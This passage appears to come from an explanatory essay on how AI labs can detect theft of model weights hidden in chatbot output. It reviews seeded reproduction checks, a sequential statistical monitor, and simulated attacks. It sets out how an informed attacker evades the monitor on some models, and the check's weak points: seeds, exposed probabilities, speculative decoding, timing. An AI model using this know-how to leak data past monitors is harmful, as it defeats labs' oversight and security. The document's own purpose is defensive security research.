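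These differences are tiny and usually don't matter. They change the answer only when the two highest totals are almost tied, because a small error can then put the wrong token first. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of their network, and a small error can also change which part a token goes through.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers put the same question to a large model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. In the paper's own experiments, which used a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates.

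Engineers can remove the differences entirely if the same software runs on the same kind of chip, but a lab that serves its model from several companies' data centres often can't arrange that. It has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can try to hide data among them.

### How much the tolerance lets through

A thief can hide at most log₂(*A*) bits at a position where the check would accept *A* different tokens. That means no bits if it would accept only one token, and at most one bit if it would accept two. With no check, a thief could pick any of the 65,000 or more tokens in a typical vocabulary and send 16 bits or more each time.

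Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft, or roughly 0.08 bits per token, which slows a thief at least 200-fold. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and a 4-terabyte model would take more than two years.

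The limit covers any hiding method, including ones not yet invented. It also assumes that the thief's accomplice outside knows the seed and the exact probabilities the model gave each token, so a real theft would probably be slower still. But the limit was measured on ordinary questions. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models and found a slowdown of 146 to 254 times on ordinary requests and only 60 to 118 times when the attacker chose the requests. A lab should plan for the lower figures. Even at 60 times, stealing a 4-terabyte model would take about eight months, and newer models may have overtaken it by then.

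False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 1% in their summary and as 0.01% in the body of the paper. If a lab checked 12,460 answers of 500 tokens each per day, the first rate could produce up to about 62,000 false alarms a day and the second about 620. Nobody could investigate 62,000 flagged tokens one at a time, and even 620 would be tedious. The lab has to combine many weak signals into a single alarm, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each lab.

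### A running test for slow leaks

Combining the signals is hard because a monitor that runs indefinitely has unlimited chances to raise a false alarm. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time has a 92% chance of at least one after 250 independent uses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that a lab can consult after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%.

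The test works like a series of bets that the server is compromised. It looks for mismatches where the winning token was well ahead, because mismatches on a clean server mostly happen where two tokens are almost tied. The lab first measures how often these clear-winner mismatches happen when it knows the server is clean. Counting all mismatches would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of answers from a clean server contained at least one, depending on the model.

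Suppose up to 20% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 after an answer with a mismatch, and multiplies it by 0.8 after one without. At 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If hidden data raised the share to 50%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 29 answers, and the monitor would raise the alarm. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that if the answers are honest, the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The other half of the 1% covers the chance that the lab mismeasured the honest rate.

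The researchers tested this on four models against two kinds of attacker. The less informed attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the check expects. The better informed attacker knows the seed and makes changes only where honest reruns often disagree too. For each case, the researchers simulated 1,000 runs of 250 answers each.

| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Less informed attacker: median answers before the alarm | Better informed attacker: fastest leak tested | Runs that caught it |
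|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 41% | 6 | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 87% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 79% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 75% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the less informed attacker in every run and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. It did badly against the better informed attacker on the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, which had more suspicious-looking mismatches in their honest traffic. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design was the cause.

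Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried an alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' classification of tokens. It missed the less informed attacker completely and went off on nearly every honest run. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to invent the rule that a single token in the worst category triggers the alarm. But it shows that the earlier method isn't enough on its own.

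A lab could probably do better than the table suggests. The researchers measured each honest rate on only 125 answers, so they had to allow a wide margin for error. By a rough calculation, if they measured a rate of 75%, the true rate could be as high as about 86% at the confidence they required, and an attacker could go undetected at any rate below that. With 12,500 answers, the upper figure would be about 76%. The simulated runs were also short, and a large lab could check 250 answers in a fraction of a second. More data would make it easier to catch an attacker who only comes close to the honest rate, but not one who matches it exactly.

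### What a slow leak could carry

The monitor never caught a leak of 0.03 bits per token on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, so it's worth working out how much that is. Suppose a lab sends out 500 billion tokens a day, or 1 terabyte at the 2 bytes per token that Rinberg assumed in estimating OpenAI's output. Then:

500 billion × 0.03 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9 billion bytes, or 1.9 gigabytes a day

At that rate, smuggling out a 4-terabyte model would take nearly six years, far longer than its weights are likely to be worth stealing. That estimate assumes every answer carries hidden data. A thief who controlled only a tenth of the servers would need almost 60 years.

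The thief also needs to receive the answers. If the lab lets out only text that responds to a customer's request, as Rinberg and colleagues recommend, the thief has to be a customer or find a way to read other customers' answers. With the check limiting the thief to 0.03 bits per token, collecting 4 terabytes would take about a quadrillion tokens. Even at an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $1 billion, the whole budget RAND allows for a top-priority state operation. Without any check, at 16 bits per token, it would cost about $2 million. A state might avoid paying by using stolen accounts or breaking into a large customer. But for a thief who has to pay, the check would meet Brundage's aim of making weights cost much more to steal than to train.

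Small secrets can still leak through the answers. A 16-character password is 128 bits, which at 0.03 bits per token fits into nine answers of 500 tokens. The key that unlocks a set of encrypted weights is about twice that size. A one-page document takes about 800,000 tokens, and the lab sends out that many in well under a second. A lab therefore shouldn't keep keys or confidential documents on its inference servers any longer than it has to.

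### What the check depends on

All of this depends on the hackers not having reached the checking machine, which is an obvious target. It should be easier to protect than the servers it checks. It doesn't need to be fast, so engineers can keep its software simple and change it rarely. It sends out little more than a verdict on each answer, so its egress limit can be very tight. The log and the seeds have to be just as trustworthy. A thief who could choose the seeds could send signals through them and still pass every comparison.

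Keeping the seed secret from the inference server helps a lot, since the monitor caught the less informed attacker within a few answers. But another machine then has to supply the random numbers, which complicates a system that engineers are trying to keep fast. A lab can also withhold the probabilities behind each token from customers. The accomplices in these experiments needed those probabilities to read the hidden data, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's main interface doesn't provide them. Withholding them wouldn't stop a slower method that works from the text alone.

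A lab also has to measure the honest rate again when it changes the model, the chips or the software, and perhaps when customers start asking different kinds of questions. Labs change their inference software often, so this could become a nuisance. Remeasuring could also be dangerous, because a lab that measured the rate on a server hackers already controlled would treat their leak as normal.

Nobody has published results for a model close to the size of a leading lab's. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The tests also left out a common way of speeding up answers, in which a small model drafts the text and the large one corrects it. Some versions of this method accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more room to hide data in the answers. The check covers only the text, so a hacker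 might still send signals through the timing of the answers.

Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the papers by Rinberg, Karvonen and Ortega-Fernandez and their colleagues, so the company clearly takes the idea seriously, but this evidence isn't fully independent of the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began putting digital signatures on all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't announced that the prototype checks all its answers, and no other lab appears to have announced full use of such a check.

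According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the project also had a different purpose, which was to counter attackers who might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own ends. A check built for that purpose doesn't have to catch hidden data. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some methods confirm only that a text is consistent with a model's calculations, and a thief's text could pass that test. To catch the thief, the check must also confirm that the model would have produced those exact words with that seed.

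The full version also finds bugs, which gives labs a more ordinary reason to install it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English questions. A lab that considers spies an unlikely threat might still pay for a check that catches such faults early.

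### Whether an agency could copy the method

An agency couldn't check its email this way, because it has no way to reproduce a diplomat's choice between "regards" and "best wishes". It can only test whether a message looks normal, and according to the 2002 theorem, a careful thief can pass that kind of test.

Some of an agency's output does come from programs, though. When an investigator asks a database for an applicant's file, the right answer is fixed, so a trusted copy of the database could reproduce it for comparison. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agreements about AI chip use, where the two sides don't trust each other's hardware. An inspector would check how well the declared calculation predicts each output and treat whatever it can't explain as a possible leak.

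For an agency's files this would catch a hacked database server that slipped extra data into its replies. It would have done nothing for OPM if the intruder got the files by asking for them with a valid login. The database would have returned the correct files, and a rerun would have matched perfectly. The same goes for the State Department's email, where the hackers used forged passes to read real messages. In both cases the thief wanted the very thing the system exists to hand over. The weights are different because no customer's question has them as its correct answer. (A rival that distils a model does want the answers themselves, and this check would approve every one.)

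Microsoft, which supplied the State Department's email, could have used a similar but simpler method. If its email service had compared each pass with a separate record of the passes the company had issued, it would have found no match for the forged ones.
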